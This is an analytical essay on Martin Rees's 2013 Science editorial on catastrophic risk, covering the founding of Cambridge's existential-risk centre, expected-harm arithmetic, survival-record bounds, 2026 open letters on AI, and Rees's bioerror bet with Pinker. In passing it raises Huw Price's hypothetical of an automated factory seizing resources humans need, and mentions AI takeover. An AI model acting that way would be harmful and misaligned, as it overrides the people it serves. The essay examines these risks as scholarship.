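# Martin Rees's 2013 Science editorial "Denial of Catastrophic Risks"

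## The editorial and the moment it appeared

"Denial of Catastrophic Risks" is a one-page editorial by the British cosmologist Martin Rees, published in *Science* on 8 March 2013. Rees argues that disasters that have never happened, above all those that new technology could cause, deserve serious research. He was then Astronomer Royal, an honorary post, and had been president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, from 2005 to 2010. He had made a longer and gloomier case in his book *Our Final Century* (2003), where he gave civilization about even odds of lasting to 2100. When the editorial appeared, he was also trying to set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype.

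An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if it permanently prevented recovery. Some writers use a threshold between the two. *Introduction* (Baum and Tonn, 2015), which opens a special issue of the journal *Futures*, covers threats that would end in the collapse of global civilization or in extinction, from supervolcanoes to nuclear war.

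Most of these dangers are low-probability, high-consequence events, meaning that they are unlikely in any given year but would do enormous damage if they happened even once. They can be compared with everyday hazards by their expected harm, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the damage it would do. For example, a hypothetical event with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a billion people has an expected harm of a million deaths a year, even though there is about a 90% chance that a century would pass without it. Rees doesn't make this calculation in the editorial, but his complaint about misplaced worry relies on similar reasoning.

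Rees uses the word "existential" loosely. He puts "existential risks" in quotation marks and means events that could cause worldwide devastation, and several of his examples, such as a regional nuclear war or a cascading failure of power grids, would probably leave most of humanity alive. His co-founder used the term differently. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, a New York Times essay published six weeks before the editorial, Price (2013) defined existential risks as roughly those catastrophic risks to our species that are "our fault" because they arise from human technology, which would exclude an asteroid that killed everyone.

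### What Rees wrote

In the opening of the editorial, which CSER's *Denial of Catastrophic Risks* (2013) reprints, Rees complains that sensational science stories and Hollywood films about the end of the world make it hard to persuade the public that a real catastrophe could arrive as unexpectedly as the 2008 financial crisis and do far more damage. He concedes that some of the scenarios in circulation may be science fiction, but holds that others may be "disquietingly real". He argues that people in rich countries worry too much about air crashes, possible carcinogens in food and low doses of radiation, and should worry more about unprecedented events that would devastate the world if they happened even once.

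Rees then claims that the main threats to human existence now come from people, not nature. He lists a growing population whose demands could degrade the biosphere beyond repair, pandemics in the megacities of the developing world, and political tension over scarce resources, which climate change would worsen. He also lists the possible downsides of new cyber-, bio- and nanotechnologies. He writes that a few individuals could soon trigger a breakdown of society "via error or terror".

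Rees uses nuclear war as his example of a danger that everyone already knows. The superpowers could have blundered into it at any time during the Cold War. Rees thinks the threat of all-out nuclear war has receded, but he sees a growing danger that states with smaller arsenals, or terrorists, might use a nuclear weapon. He also thinks new superpowers could face a standoff like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and that leaders might handle it less well or have less luck.

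Rees begins the newer worries with networks such as electricity grids, air traffic control, international finance and just-in-time delivery. Their benefits are obvious, but a rare failure could cascade through the whole system and do enough harm to outweigh them. Social media could spread panic from a local crisis almost instantly. Rees also notes rising concern about cyberattacks by criminals or hostile states. He expects synthetic biology, the design and construction of new organisms, to do much for medicine and farming. But if making new organisms became routine, he doubts that the natural world, or even our own species, would remain unscathed for long.

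Rees then asks whether we should worry about another science-fiction scenario, in which a network of computers develops "a mind of its own" and threatens everyone, but he does not answer. He mentions AI only once more, near the end, in a list of threats that are hard to quantify, alongside biotechnology, cybertechnology and runaway climate change. He gives no probability or date for an AI disaster and does not explain how one would come about.

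Rees expects some readers to dismiss all this as a jeremiad, a long lament that foretells doom, since human societies have lived through storms, earthquakes and pestilence for thousands of years. He replies that the human-made threats are new, so we have only a "limited time base" for them, meaning a short period of exposure. The shorter that period, the less we can infer from our survival about the danger. He adds that we cannot be confident that governments would cope.

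Rees concludes that this is why a group of natural and social scientists in Cambridge plans a research programme to identify the most genuine of these risks and work out how to make society more resilient to them. He does not name the group, CSER, so a reader who had missed the news of the previous autumn would not have learned of it from the editorial. The word "denial" appears only in the title. In the text, Rees describes misdirected worry, which is a milder charge because people can fail to think about a danger without denying it.

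### The argument step by step

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case runs like this:

1. People worry about minor hazards more than about disasters without precedent.
2. The main threats to humanity are now human-made, and they are new.
3. Humanity's long survival is therefore weak reassurance about them.
4. These risks are hard to quantify, but study can sort the fictional from the really possible.
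5. So research should begin.

Rees concludes with a modest request for a research programme. He does not call for a ban, a treaty or a new regulator. His request requires only the judgement that some of the scenarios are likely enough to be worth studying, not an estimate of how likely any disaster is. In a radio interview with WNYC Studios in late 2012, he compared the effort to house insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. The comparison slightly favours his case, because insurers know how often houses burn down and nobody has such a record for engineered plagues.

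Public worry about food additives is no evidence that engineered plagues are likely; at most it helps explain why so few people had studied them. The newness of the threats matters much more to Rees's argument. If they were as old as earthquakes, several thousand years of human survival would count heavily against his alarm, and he would have little answer to critics who call him a doom-monger. The least defended part of the editorial is the hope that study can separate real dangers from imaginary ones, which Rees asserts in his closing lines without offering a method.

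### From a taxi in Copenhagen to "Terminator studies"

The Cambridge plan goes back to the summer of 2011, when Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn. By Price's account, Tallinn said he considered himself as likely to die in an AI-related accident as of heart disease or cancer. Price was about to move to Cambridge to take up a chair of philosophy named after Bertrand Russell, who spent his last years campaigning against nuclear weapons. He already knew Rees, then Master of Trinity College, and thought he might bring together Rees, Tallinn and their circles. He took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, and the three agreed to found a centre.

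The project was publicly known by April 2012, but the press took notice only after the University of Cambridge announced it in late November. The coverage was extensive and nearly all about robots. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a picture of the Terminator, the killer machine of the Arnold Schwarzenegger films. Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* said that the university was opening a centre for "Terminator studies". On the forum LessWrong, betterthanwell (2012) listed 16 of the stories in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines*. A commenter found that eight had a picture from the Terminator films and eleven mentioned the films in the text. Only the New Scientist story had no Terminator picture and named neither Schwarzenegger nor HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In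 that story, *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction*, Coghlan (2012) quoted Rees on "threats to our very existence stemming from human activity" and included nuclear war and laboratory-made plagues alongside robots.

Some observers found the focus on robots odd. net.wars' *Robot wars* (2012) pointed out that the founders' short description of the project listed biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change, while the coverage was all about robots. Practical Ethics' *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on an Oxford blog, contrasted a series of red-eyed-robot headlines with what it called the real story, a plan to explore threats to human survival in general.

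Journalists were not solely responsible for the focus on AI, since anyone working from the University of Cambridge's announcement would have written mainly about intelligent machines. The announcement opens with the mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in 1965 that an ultra-intelligent machine would set off an "intelligence explosion", and most of it is about AI. It quotes Price at length and reports Tallinn's views on machine intelligence, but it doesn't quote Rees and has only one sentence about him, on how he joined and what books he had written.

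The founders wanted respectability, which the Terminator pictures were unlikely to bring. Hui (2012), in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, an Associated Press report, quoted Price as saying that people tended to regard the subject as "a flakey concern" and that he hoped to push it forward "in the respectable scientific community". Rees told WNYC Studios that hardly anyone was thinking about these risks, so "flaky" scaremongers might take them over. He agreed with his interviewer that news coverage follows the scale of the mayhem and takes little account of its likelihood, and concluded that academics should decide which risks deserve attention. The editorial's opening complaint about Hollywood therefore looks like a response to what had happened in November, and *Science* was a highly respectable place to publish it.

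The research programme that Rees described to *Science*'s readers was still only planned. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, commented under betterthanwell's post that CSER had founders but no employees and was still gathering seed money. Months after the editorial, Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then CSER's acting academic manager, wrote in *Update on establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* that the centre would hire a full research team no earlier than the following spring, and only if it received a European grant.

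### Machines or microbes

The three founders differed in what they feared. Tallinn worried about AI, and AI had drawn Price in too. In his New York Times essay, Price thought Tallinn's estimate in the taxi too pessimistic but argued that the worry was sound. He reasoned that human intelligence is an accident of biology, shaped by tight limits such as the width of the birth canal and the energy a body can spare. It has stayed much the same for many thousands of years, and it accounts for our control over our surroundings. In his view, technology may soon do what brains do, faster and better, and the one thing that has always been fixed about the human situation will then change.

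To people who doubt that machines could ever be intelligent, Price answers that the important question is what they can do. An automated furniture factory with a simple goal could be dangerous, even if it couldn't write philosophy, if it found that it could raise its output by seizing resources we need to live. He also argues that we can study the brain, and that anyone who understood how it works could in principle copy it. Finally, he says that anyone who thinks machines will get no further than the level of a fish or an early mammal must explain what biology did next that no machine could do. These replies make it hard to call machine intelligence impossible, but they do little to show that it would come soon, and Price acknowledges that he has no particular expertise.

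Rees put biological risks first. Price remarks that biotechnology gets most of the attention in Rees's work, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in the same LessWrong discussion, called biological risks Rees's "no.1 concern", though he added that this did not mean Rees was unconcerned about AI. When WNYC Studios asked Rees for the least likely existential risk, he named the runaway computer, saying he hoped it had no probability but did not know. When io9 asked which technology troubled him most, he answered that it would be premature to pick one, but in a later interview with Scientific American he put biological error and biological terror at the top of his personal list. The editorial's two brief mentions of AI fit his uncertainty about AI risk and his greater concern about biology.

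### Earlier versions

Little of the wording in the *Science* editorial was new. Rees had made an early version of its case in a short article that the Guardian printed on 26 November 2012, the day after the university's news broke, under a heading about "Terminator studies". A commenter under betterthanwell's post noticed that the film appeared only in that heading. The article itself described existential risk clearly and without science fiction. It gave more room to dangers other than AI, which made the commenter wonder whether the founders disagreed.

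In January 2013, the online magazine Edge put its annual question to a long list of scientists and writers. *What Should We Be Worried About?* (2013) asked for worries that the public was not yet aware of. Rees also contributed an answer, titled "We Are In Denial About Catastrophic Risks". Afflictor's blog post *A Few Individuals Could, Via Error Or Terror, Trigger A Societal Breakdown* quotes enough of it to compare with the radio interview and the editorial.

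| Point | WNYC Studios interview, late 2012 | Edge answer, January 2013, from Afflictor | *Science* editorial, March 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor worries | carcinogens in food, train crashes | air crashes, carcinogens in food | air crashes, possible carcinogens in food, low radiation doses |
| Why one event matters | "even one occurrence is too many" | "even once would be too often" | worldwide devastation "if they occurred even once" |
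| Small groups | a "village idiot" with global reach | a few individuals, "via error or terror" | a few individuals, "via error or terror" |
| Past survival | asteroids no likelier than in Neanderthal times; the new threats are our own | "limited timebase" for new threats | "limited time base" for new threats |

The changes between January and March mostly soften his claims. In the Edge answer, Rees called the new technologies "even more worrying" than ecological shocks, but in *Science* he gave the two equal weight. He also dropped a line about having "zero grounds for confidence" that we can survive the worst that future technologies could do.

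Some of the editorial's material had already appeared in Rees's foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). There he wrote that superpowers could have "stumbled towards Armageddon through muddle and miscalculation", that people fret about carcinogens and train crashes, and that the public is "in denial". By March 2013 he had been making the argument in much the same words for at least five years, in books and newspapers, on websites and on the radio, so a later writer who repeats it may never have read the editorial.

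## Are extreme risks neglected?

Rees's first premise is that people worry about small hazards and overlook unprecedented disasters. The editorial's title calls this denial, which can mean three different faults. People might underestimate the probability of a catastrophe. They might estimate it fairly but still give the danger less time and money than its size warrants. Or they might refuse to consider it at all. A minister who expects another pandemic but lets the stock of masks run down has neglected the risk without underestimating it. Someone who laughs at the idea of a machine uprising has dismissed it without estimating its probability.

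When Rees used "denial" outside the title, he mostly meant neglect. In *The overlooked risks that threaten our world*, an interview for the World Economic Forum's 2014 meeting, he called governments and corporations "in denial" about new risks that he granted were unlikely. He attributed this to the difficulty of getting anyone to pay for protection against things that will probably never happen. One of his examples was the September 11 attacks. He said a student's suspicious behaviour at a flying school raised no alarm because almost nobody had imagined people flying airliners into buildings. That is a failure of imagination, and calling it denial seems unfair to the people at the school.

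### Lives multiplied by probability

A charge of neglect needs some standard for how much attention is enough. The usual one is that attention should follow expected harm. Rees relied on it in 2015, in Scientific American's *Meet the Co-Founder of an Apocalypse Think Tank*, when he said that CSER would have earned its keep if it cut the probability of catastrophe by "one part in a million". With 8 billion lives at stake, the sum is:

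8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 expected deaths averted

Air crashes, one of the worries Rees considers overdone, kill a few hundred airline passengers and crew in most years. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, assume about three serious airline accidents a year. If each killed 200 people, 600 would die each year, so Rees's tiny reduction would be worth as much as preventing more than a decade of such crashes.

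The figure of 8,000 assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone and that its probability falls by a millionth in absolute terms, say from 1% to 0.9999%. If Rees meant a millionth of the existing risk, and that risk were 1%, the figure would be 80 lives. If the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, the original 8,000 would fall to 800. But the figure leaves out everyone who would have lived later, and counting them would make it enormously larger.

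The comparison with aviation is also a little unfair to people who worry about air crashes. Few people die in them partly because airlines and regulators have worried about crashes for decades. The value of spending another pound or hour on a danger depends on how much harm it would prevent, which can be very little even when the danger is huge. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in a 2012 post on Practical Ethics that effort should go where it reduces risk most, which requires some idea of how likely each danger is and how hard it would be to handle. He thought this favoured work on future human-made risks, because a little forethought can reduce them more easily than it can reduce existing dangers.

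But nobody could ever check whether CSER had lowered the risk by one in a million, lowered it by one in a billion, or raised it. Anyone seeking money for almost any project could claim a one-in-a-million effect on human survival and arrive at the same figure of 8,000 lives. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is eternal. If someone treats extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it outrank every other problem.

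Sandberg also saw this difficulty, and in a comment under his post he suggested 1 in 7 billion a year as an obvious cut-off. With 7 billion people alive, a risk below that means less than one expected death a year, even if the event would kill everybody. But he noted that some utilitarian arguments would put the cut-off far lower, and that human error is far more likely than 1 in 7 billion. If every argument for a risk estimate has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, one would need three or four independent arguments before a figure that small could be trusted.

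The best reply is that the tiny number in Rees's remark measures the centre's effect, not the size of the danger. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe this century were 1 in 100. To lower it by one in a million, CSER would have to remove one ten-thousandth of the risk, which is a modest ambition for a research centre. Pascal's problem arises when the danger itself is minute. Sandberg's example is demon summoning, which he thought too unlikely to deserve any research. He contrasted it with a large asteroid that might hit the Earth, with experts disagreeing widely about the odds. Most people would happily pay astronomers to find out, even if the risk seemed low at first.

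This reply works only if the danger is not minute, which is part of what the research is supposed to establish, and it doesn't make the centre's effect easier to measure. It does support a small programme better than a large one. Richards and colleagues think some research on unlikely extinction events is worthwhile, but they object to making extinction by AI a global priority. Rees asked in the editorial only for a research programme, so their objection doesn't apply to his request.

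### The silliness heuristic

Sandberg's post about the "Terminator" headlines that greeted CSER deals with denial in its strongest sense, refusing to look at a risk. He proposed that people use a "silliness heuristic" and dismiss a message without further thought if it seems silly on the surface. An idea can seem silly because it offends common sense, makes no practical difference to the listener, would make the listener look foolish for taking it seriously, or is unwelcome in the listener's community. It can also seem silly by association, as when a serious worry about machine intelligence resembles a film plot, whatever the merits of the worry.

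Sandberg says the press then reinforces the habit. A university as old as Cambridge studying killer robots makes a good story, and editors illustrate it with the image everyone knows. Other papers copy the story, and readers, including other journalists, get their idea of the subject from the pictures.

Sandberg thought the heuristic had some merit, since it filters out a lot of nonsense. But he argued that people learn it from ordinary experience, which is a poor guide to things that have never happened. He also doubted that scholars could easily get around it, because bland language would lose the interest of the public and grant bodies, and important people are as prone to the reaction as anyone else. He preferred to lead an audience slowly from one sensible proposition to the next, though he warned that this might take a lifetime. Rees's editorial follows a somewhat similar order, starting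 with the financial crisis and nuclear war, then discussing power grids and synthetic biology before mentioning a computer network with a mind of its own.

This is a plausible account of how people dismiss strange risks, but Sandberg ran no experiment, and the headlines are his main evidence. A commenter who had done risk analysis for large infrastructure projects recalled that risks outside normal experience were "quickly ignored" there too, but that is only one person's recollection. People also laugh at false alarms for the same reasons, so the heuristic can't show that a dismissed risk is real.

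### What the experiments found

The best-known experiments on the subject tested how bad people think extinction would be. They build on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to think that the greater difference is between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second would prevent all future generations from existing.

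In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British students about human extinction. Participants thought that extinction needed to be prevented, but they did not generally find it much worse than a near-extinction from which humanity could recover.

The researchers then varied the question. More people found extinction uniquely bad when the victims were an animal species, when human extinction involved less direct harm, or when the researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences. People also found it uniquely bad when it meant losing a utopian future. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate death and suffering and think less about what would be lost later.

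In the British Psychological Society's research digest, Warren reported the suggestion that cognitive biases could partly explain why societies do too little about such risks. The effect of the prompts supports this, since a reminder should not change the answers of people who had firmly decided that the distant future didn't matter. But the usual answer need not be a mistake. In Parfit's example, with 8 billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills all 8 billion, only 80 million more. Anyone who counts only deaths among the living will see a much bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars, and whether to count people who don't yet exist is a moral question.

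The results are mixed for Rees's premise. They count against outright refusal, at least among people a researcher has asked, and they give one reason people might undervalue extinction in particular. But most of the disasters in the editorial would leave survivors, and participants already regarded near-extinction as terrible, so the experiments do little to explain why anyone would neglect a regional nuclear war or the collapse of a power grid. They also did not test whether people underestimate the odds of such disasters, or examine how governments set their budgets.

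### Attention to AI in 2026

Whatever was true in 2013, people now seem willing to consider the danger from AI. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast, though they may be worried about jobs or schools rather than extinction. A year earlier, Prince Harry and others had called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost all mental tasks, until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely (Fortune, 2025). In September 2026, King Charles met leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies in Scotland to discuss how people can keep control of AI (Gioino, 2026, *King Charles III holds court with AI’s biggest players*).

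In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. AInauten's *Experts are warning* reports 1,367 signatures on what appears to be the same letter, mainly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used the letter to argue that concern about catastrophe is no longer a fringe position.

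On 16 September, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, to express "extreme concern" about the pace of AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026). Writing as mathematicians, they stated in the *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* that none of them had any significant involvement with AI companies. They wrote that in three months the leading models had gone from the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions in mathematics. According to a Ukrainian summary, Kovalenko's *Mathematicians Speak of an Extraordinary Threat from AI* (2026), they reasoned that equally fast progress in cyberattacks, autonomous weapons or biological agents would be dangerous. They wanted the society to publicly acknowledge an emergency and tell the government and the media, but they proposed no plan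 for regulation and no moratorium.

Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explained why mathematicians should speak up. People still responded to such warnings by asking "haven't we heard this before?" and "isn't this just hype from the AI companies?" Suspicion of hype is a newer reason for dismissing warnings than thinking them silly, and it explains why the organisers excluded anyone with ties to the industry. The mathematician Terence Tao, who hosted Green's post, supported the letter but could not sign it because he had collaborated with AI firms. Green's post does not mention Rees, so there is no good reason to count the letter as part of Rees's campaign.

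This kind of attention is different from money and researchers. Signing a letter takes a few minutes, and most of the mathematicians who signed presumably went back to mathematics. Luckhurst (2026) reports in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* that about 500 more had endorsed the letter by November. By then the Royal Society had hosted a conference on mathematics in the age of AI, with about 300 people attending in person and 700 online. Luckhurst doubted that this was the response the signatories had in mind.

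Far more money goes into building AI now than in 2013. Investment in generative AI alone reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. In 2019, Schubert and colleagues described the resources devoted to preventing extinction as relatively small, and a surge of public concern does not by itself change that. For AI, then, Rees's premise can now be defended only in its milder form, that the effort is too small for the danger, and whether that is true depends on how large the danger is. The attention to AI also does not show that interest in engineered plagues or failing power grids has grown.

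### The complaint that extinction is a distraction

Some critics think extreme risks from AI get too much attention. In 2023, *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors argued that talk of doom fuels a race between nations, which brings technology companies investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Richards and colleagues add that governments can pass only so many laws a year and that academics have limited time. They think making extinction by AI a global priority would draw effort away from tackling surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions, as well as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

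Price and Connelly, who was then CSER's director, replied to *Nature* within weeks and thanked Rees for his comments on their draft. They called it absurd to suppose that people cannot worry about two things at once. Their more important argument was that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. They pointed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals might fail in the cold. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real risk nearer 1 in 100.

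Price and Connelly suggested the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for AI that could threaten the species. They argued that *Nature*'s editors could not possibly know that the danger was that small. This is a fair criticism of *Nature*'s use of the word "fearmongering". But the rule also makes any sufficiently frightening claim very hard to dismiss, which brings it close to Pascal's wager again. Their further advice to listen to the relevant experts, who disagree, keeps it from going that far.

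Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026) give the fullest examination of the distraction argument in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*. They reconstruct it as a claim that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether such talk causes it, and whether it draws attention away from present harms.

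Swoboda and colleagues find most of the links weak. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. Executives also dominated policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries, usually by playing risks down. California's governor vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models, yet signed several on deepfakes and other current problems. Swoboda and colleagues also cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while concern about extinction rose, and they conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported". They allow that some trade-offs are real, since removing bias from training data, for instance, might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

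Their evidence is weaker on the question that matters most to Richards and colleagues, which is whether talk of extinction draws interest away from present harms. Search trends can't rule out that interest in present harms grew less than it would have without that talk. Most of their examples also date from 2023 and 2024, before attention surged in 2026.

Rees's complaint assumes that attention is limited. If people could simply add extinction to their other worries, it would not matter how much they fretted about carcinogens and air crashes. In the 2014 interview he asked for more time and energy for catastrophic risks "rather than focusing mainly on" familiar ones, which means shifting attention away from the familiar ones. He therefore can't rely on Price and Connelly's answer that people can worry about two things at once, and has to show that the dangers he wants people to think about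 are worse than the ones they would neglect.

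## Can past survival reassure us, and can the risks be measured?

Most of the new dangers have not yet harmed anyone, so Rees can't show that they are worse than the old ones by counting victims. He argues that humanity's long survival is good evidence about old dangers but poor evidence about new ones, because the "time base" for our exposure to the new ones is so short. A simple formula shows how much the length of the time base matters.

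### Surviving for T years

Suppose a disaster has the same probability, r, in every year, whatever happened in the years before. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through T years is 1 − r multiplied by itself T times. When r is small, this is very close to:

chance of surviving T years ≈ exp(−rT)

Here exp(−rT) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −rT.

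*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural events had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping out the species each year, the chance of lasting this long would be about 2 in a billion, so the natural risk is very probably lower than that. But nuclear weapons had existed for only 68 years when Rees's editorial appeared in 2013. Avoiding an all-out nuclear war for that long is weak evidence of safety, because even if one had a 1 in 100 chance of breaking out each year, the world would have had about an even chance of avoiding it for the whole period.

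Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this reasoning to set an upper limit on the annual risk of extinction from natural causes. If that risk were above 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had less than a 10% chance of surviving its 200,000 years so far. If it were above 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been less than one in a million. The limits are stricter for the whole genus *Homo*, which is about 2 million years old. The table applies the same two tests to nuclear weapons and to synthetic biology, which it dates from 2010, when Craig Venter's institute announced the first cell controlled by a synthetic genome.

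| Record of survival | Annual risk that leaves a 10% chance of survival | Annual risk that leaves a one-in-a-million chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Nuclear weapons, 68 years to 2013 | 1 in 30 | 1 in 5 |
| Synthetic genomes, 3 years to 2013 | about 1 in 2 | 99 in 100 |

Three years without a catastrophe from synthetic genomes rule out almost nothing, and waiting longer helps only slowly. For nuclear weapons, the 10% limit (the annual risk that would leave a 10% chance of having avoided catastrophe so far) fell only from 1 in 30 in 2013 to about 1 in 36 by 2026.

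### Only survivors can count the years

The bound on natural risk relies on humanity's long record of survival, but that record might reflect luck rather than low risk. Only a species that has survived can study its own past, so every observer would find a record of survival even if the risk had been high.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by adding a step to their model between the first humans and the first who could make scientific observations. If that step happens at a random time, the bias is small. For example, if species typically die out within 1,000 years but need a million years, on average, to develop science, nearly all of them die out first. The few that succeed do so after about 1,000 years, so they look back on a short history. Our own history is long, so we are probably not one of these species. In the simplest version of the model, the limits changed by less than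 a factor of two, however long science took to develop.

The bias becomes severe only if a species needs a nearly fixed time, such as 195,000 years, to develop science. Every species able to study its own past would then find a long record of survival, even if the danger had been great. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a nearly fixed time implausible, because human development has not followed a set schedule. Some people in Africa were making artwork and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

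They also checked their limits against evidence that should be less subject to this bias. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, and asteroids at least 5 km across hit the Earth about once every 6 million years. Very large volcanic eruptions are more frequent, at about one every 17,000 years by one estimate, but they don't necessarily threaten extinction. Archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the most severe eruption of the past 2 million years.

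The problem hardly arises for most of the disasters in Rees's editorial, because they would leave survivors.

The bound gives some support to Rees's claim that the main threats to human existence now come from people. A natural risk of 1 in 87,000 a year is only about 1 in 870 a century, so human-made dangers could exceed it without being very likely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give the example of the Cuban missile crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only 1 nuclear war in 1,000 ended in extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. This estimate depends on Kennedy's guess and on the assumed 1 in 1,000.

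The claim is weaker for catastrophes that leave survivors. The 1918 influenza was natural, and it killed tens of millions of people. Modern life can also make natural dangers worse, as when air travel spreads a disease that would once have stayed local. The bound doesn't cover this added danger, but it implies that modern conditions would have to have multiplied the natural risk at least 14 times for a natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of extinction.

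### What a short record leaves open

A short record does not show that a risk is high. If the yearly chance of nuclear war were one in a million, the world would almost certainly have reached 2013 without one. Suppose someone in 1945 thought that a yearly risk of 1 in 100 and a negligible risk were equally likely. After 68 years without a nuclear war, they should think there is about a one-in-three chance that the higher figure is right. Survival is somewhat reassuring, but their estimate still depends mostly on what they believed in 1945. Rees says only that we can infer little from a short record, and he is right. He needs other evidence to show that any particular technology is dangerous.

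The formula also assumes that the risk never changes, but people learn to defend themselves. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and scientists developed vaccines against Covid-19 within a year. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and our ability to learn about the threat and respond would also have to fail. This is a good reason to think extinction much less likely than catastrophe. The argument is less reassuring about a disaster that does most of its damage the first time, because people learn mainly from dangers they have already met. And if a dangerous technology becomes cheaper and easier to use, the risk can rise faster than the defences improve.

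### A $400 bet on error or terror

Rees once predicted, on the subject of "error or terror", that one incident of bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, and that those six months would begin before the end of 2020. He posted the prediction on Long Bets, a website where people stake money for charity on claims about the future. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has written two books on the historical decline of violence, poverty and disease, took the other side in 2017. The Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020) lists their wager as bet number 9, with a stake of $400.

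The terms cover accidents as well as attacks. Bob Ostertag, in *All We Have Is Each Other*, quotes Rees's definition of bioerror as something with the same effect as a terror attack that "rises from inadvertence rather than evil intent". Casualties should ideally include people who needed hospital treatment, so the terms did not require a million deaths. Indirect deaths did not count. The casualty count would be the highest figure from the World Health Organization (WHO) or either of two other health bodies.

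Pinker argued that when an extreme and specific kind of event has never happened, "the odds are stacked against it". Known attacks and accidents had been far smaller. A cult in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning in the 1980s and killed nobody, the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and an anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons plant killed at least 66. He added that few people want senseless destruction, and that fewer still have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a dangerous germ. This argument is reasonable for terrorism but applies less well to accidents, which can happen even to careful scientists who don't want to hurt anyone.

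Covid-19 then killed more than a million people before the end of September 2020. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depends on how the virus began to spread. Rees and Pinker conferred by email in the first week of January 2021, as they describe in their New Statesman article *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees 2021). Most experts thought the virus had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But neither man thought he could rule out a leak of an altered virus from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and they agreed at once to wait for better evidence.

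The evidence on Covid's origin is still in dispute. An expert group convened by the WHO concluded in June 2025 that the weight of the available evidence suggests a spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The WHO's director-general still said that all hypotheses must remain under consideration, and urged China to share what it knows. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) argues that the virus came from a laboratory. Turley (2026), in *This is Going to Surprise Some People*, reported that Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's Covid response, had changed his mind. Jha told CNN that a leak from the Wuhan institute was now the most likely explanation, though his opinion is weak evidence compared with the missing records from Wuhan.

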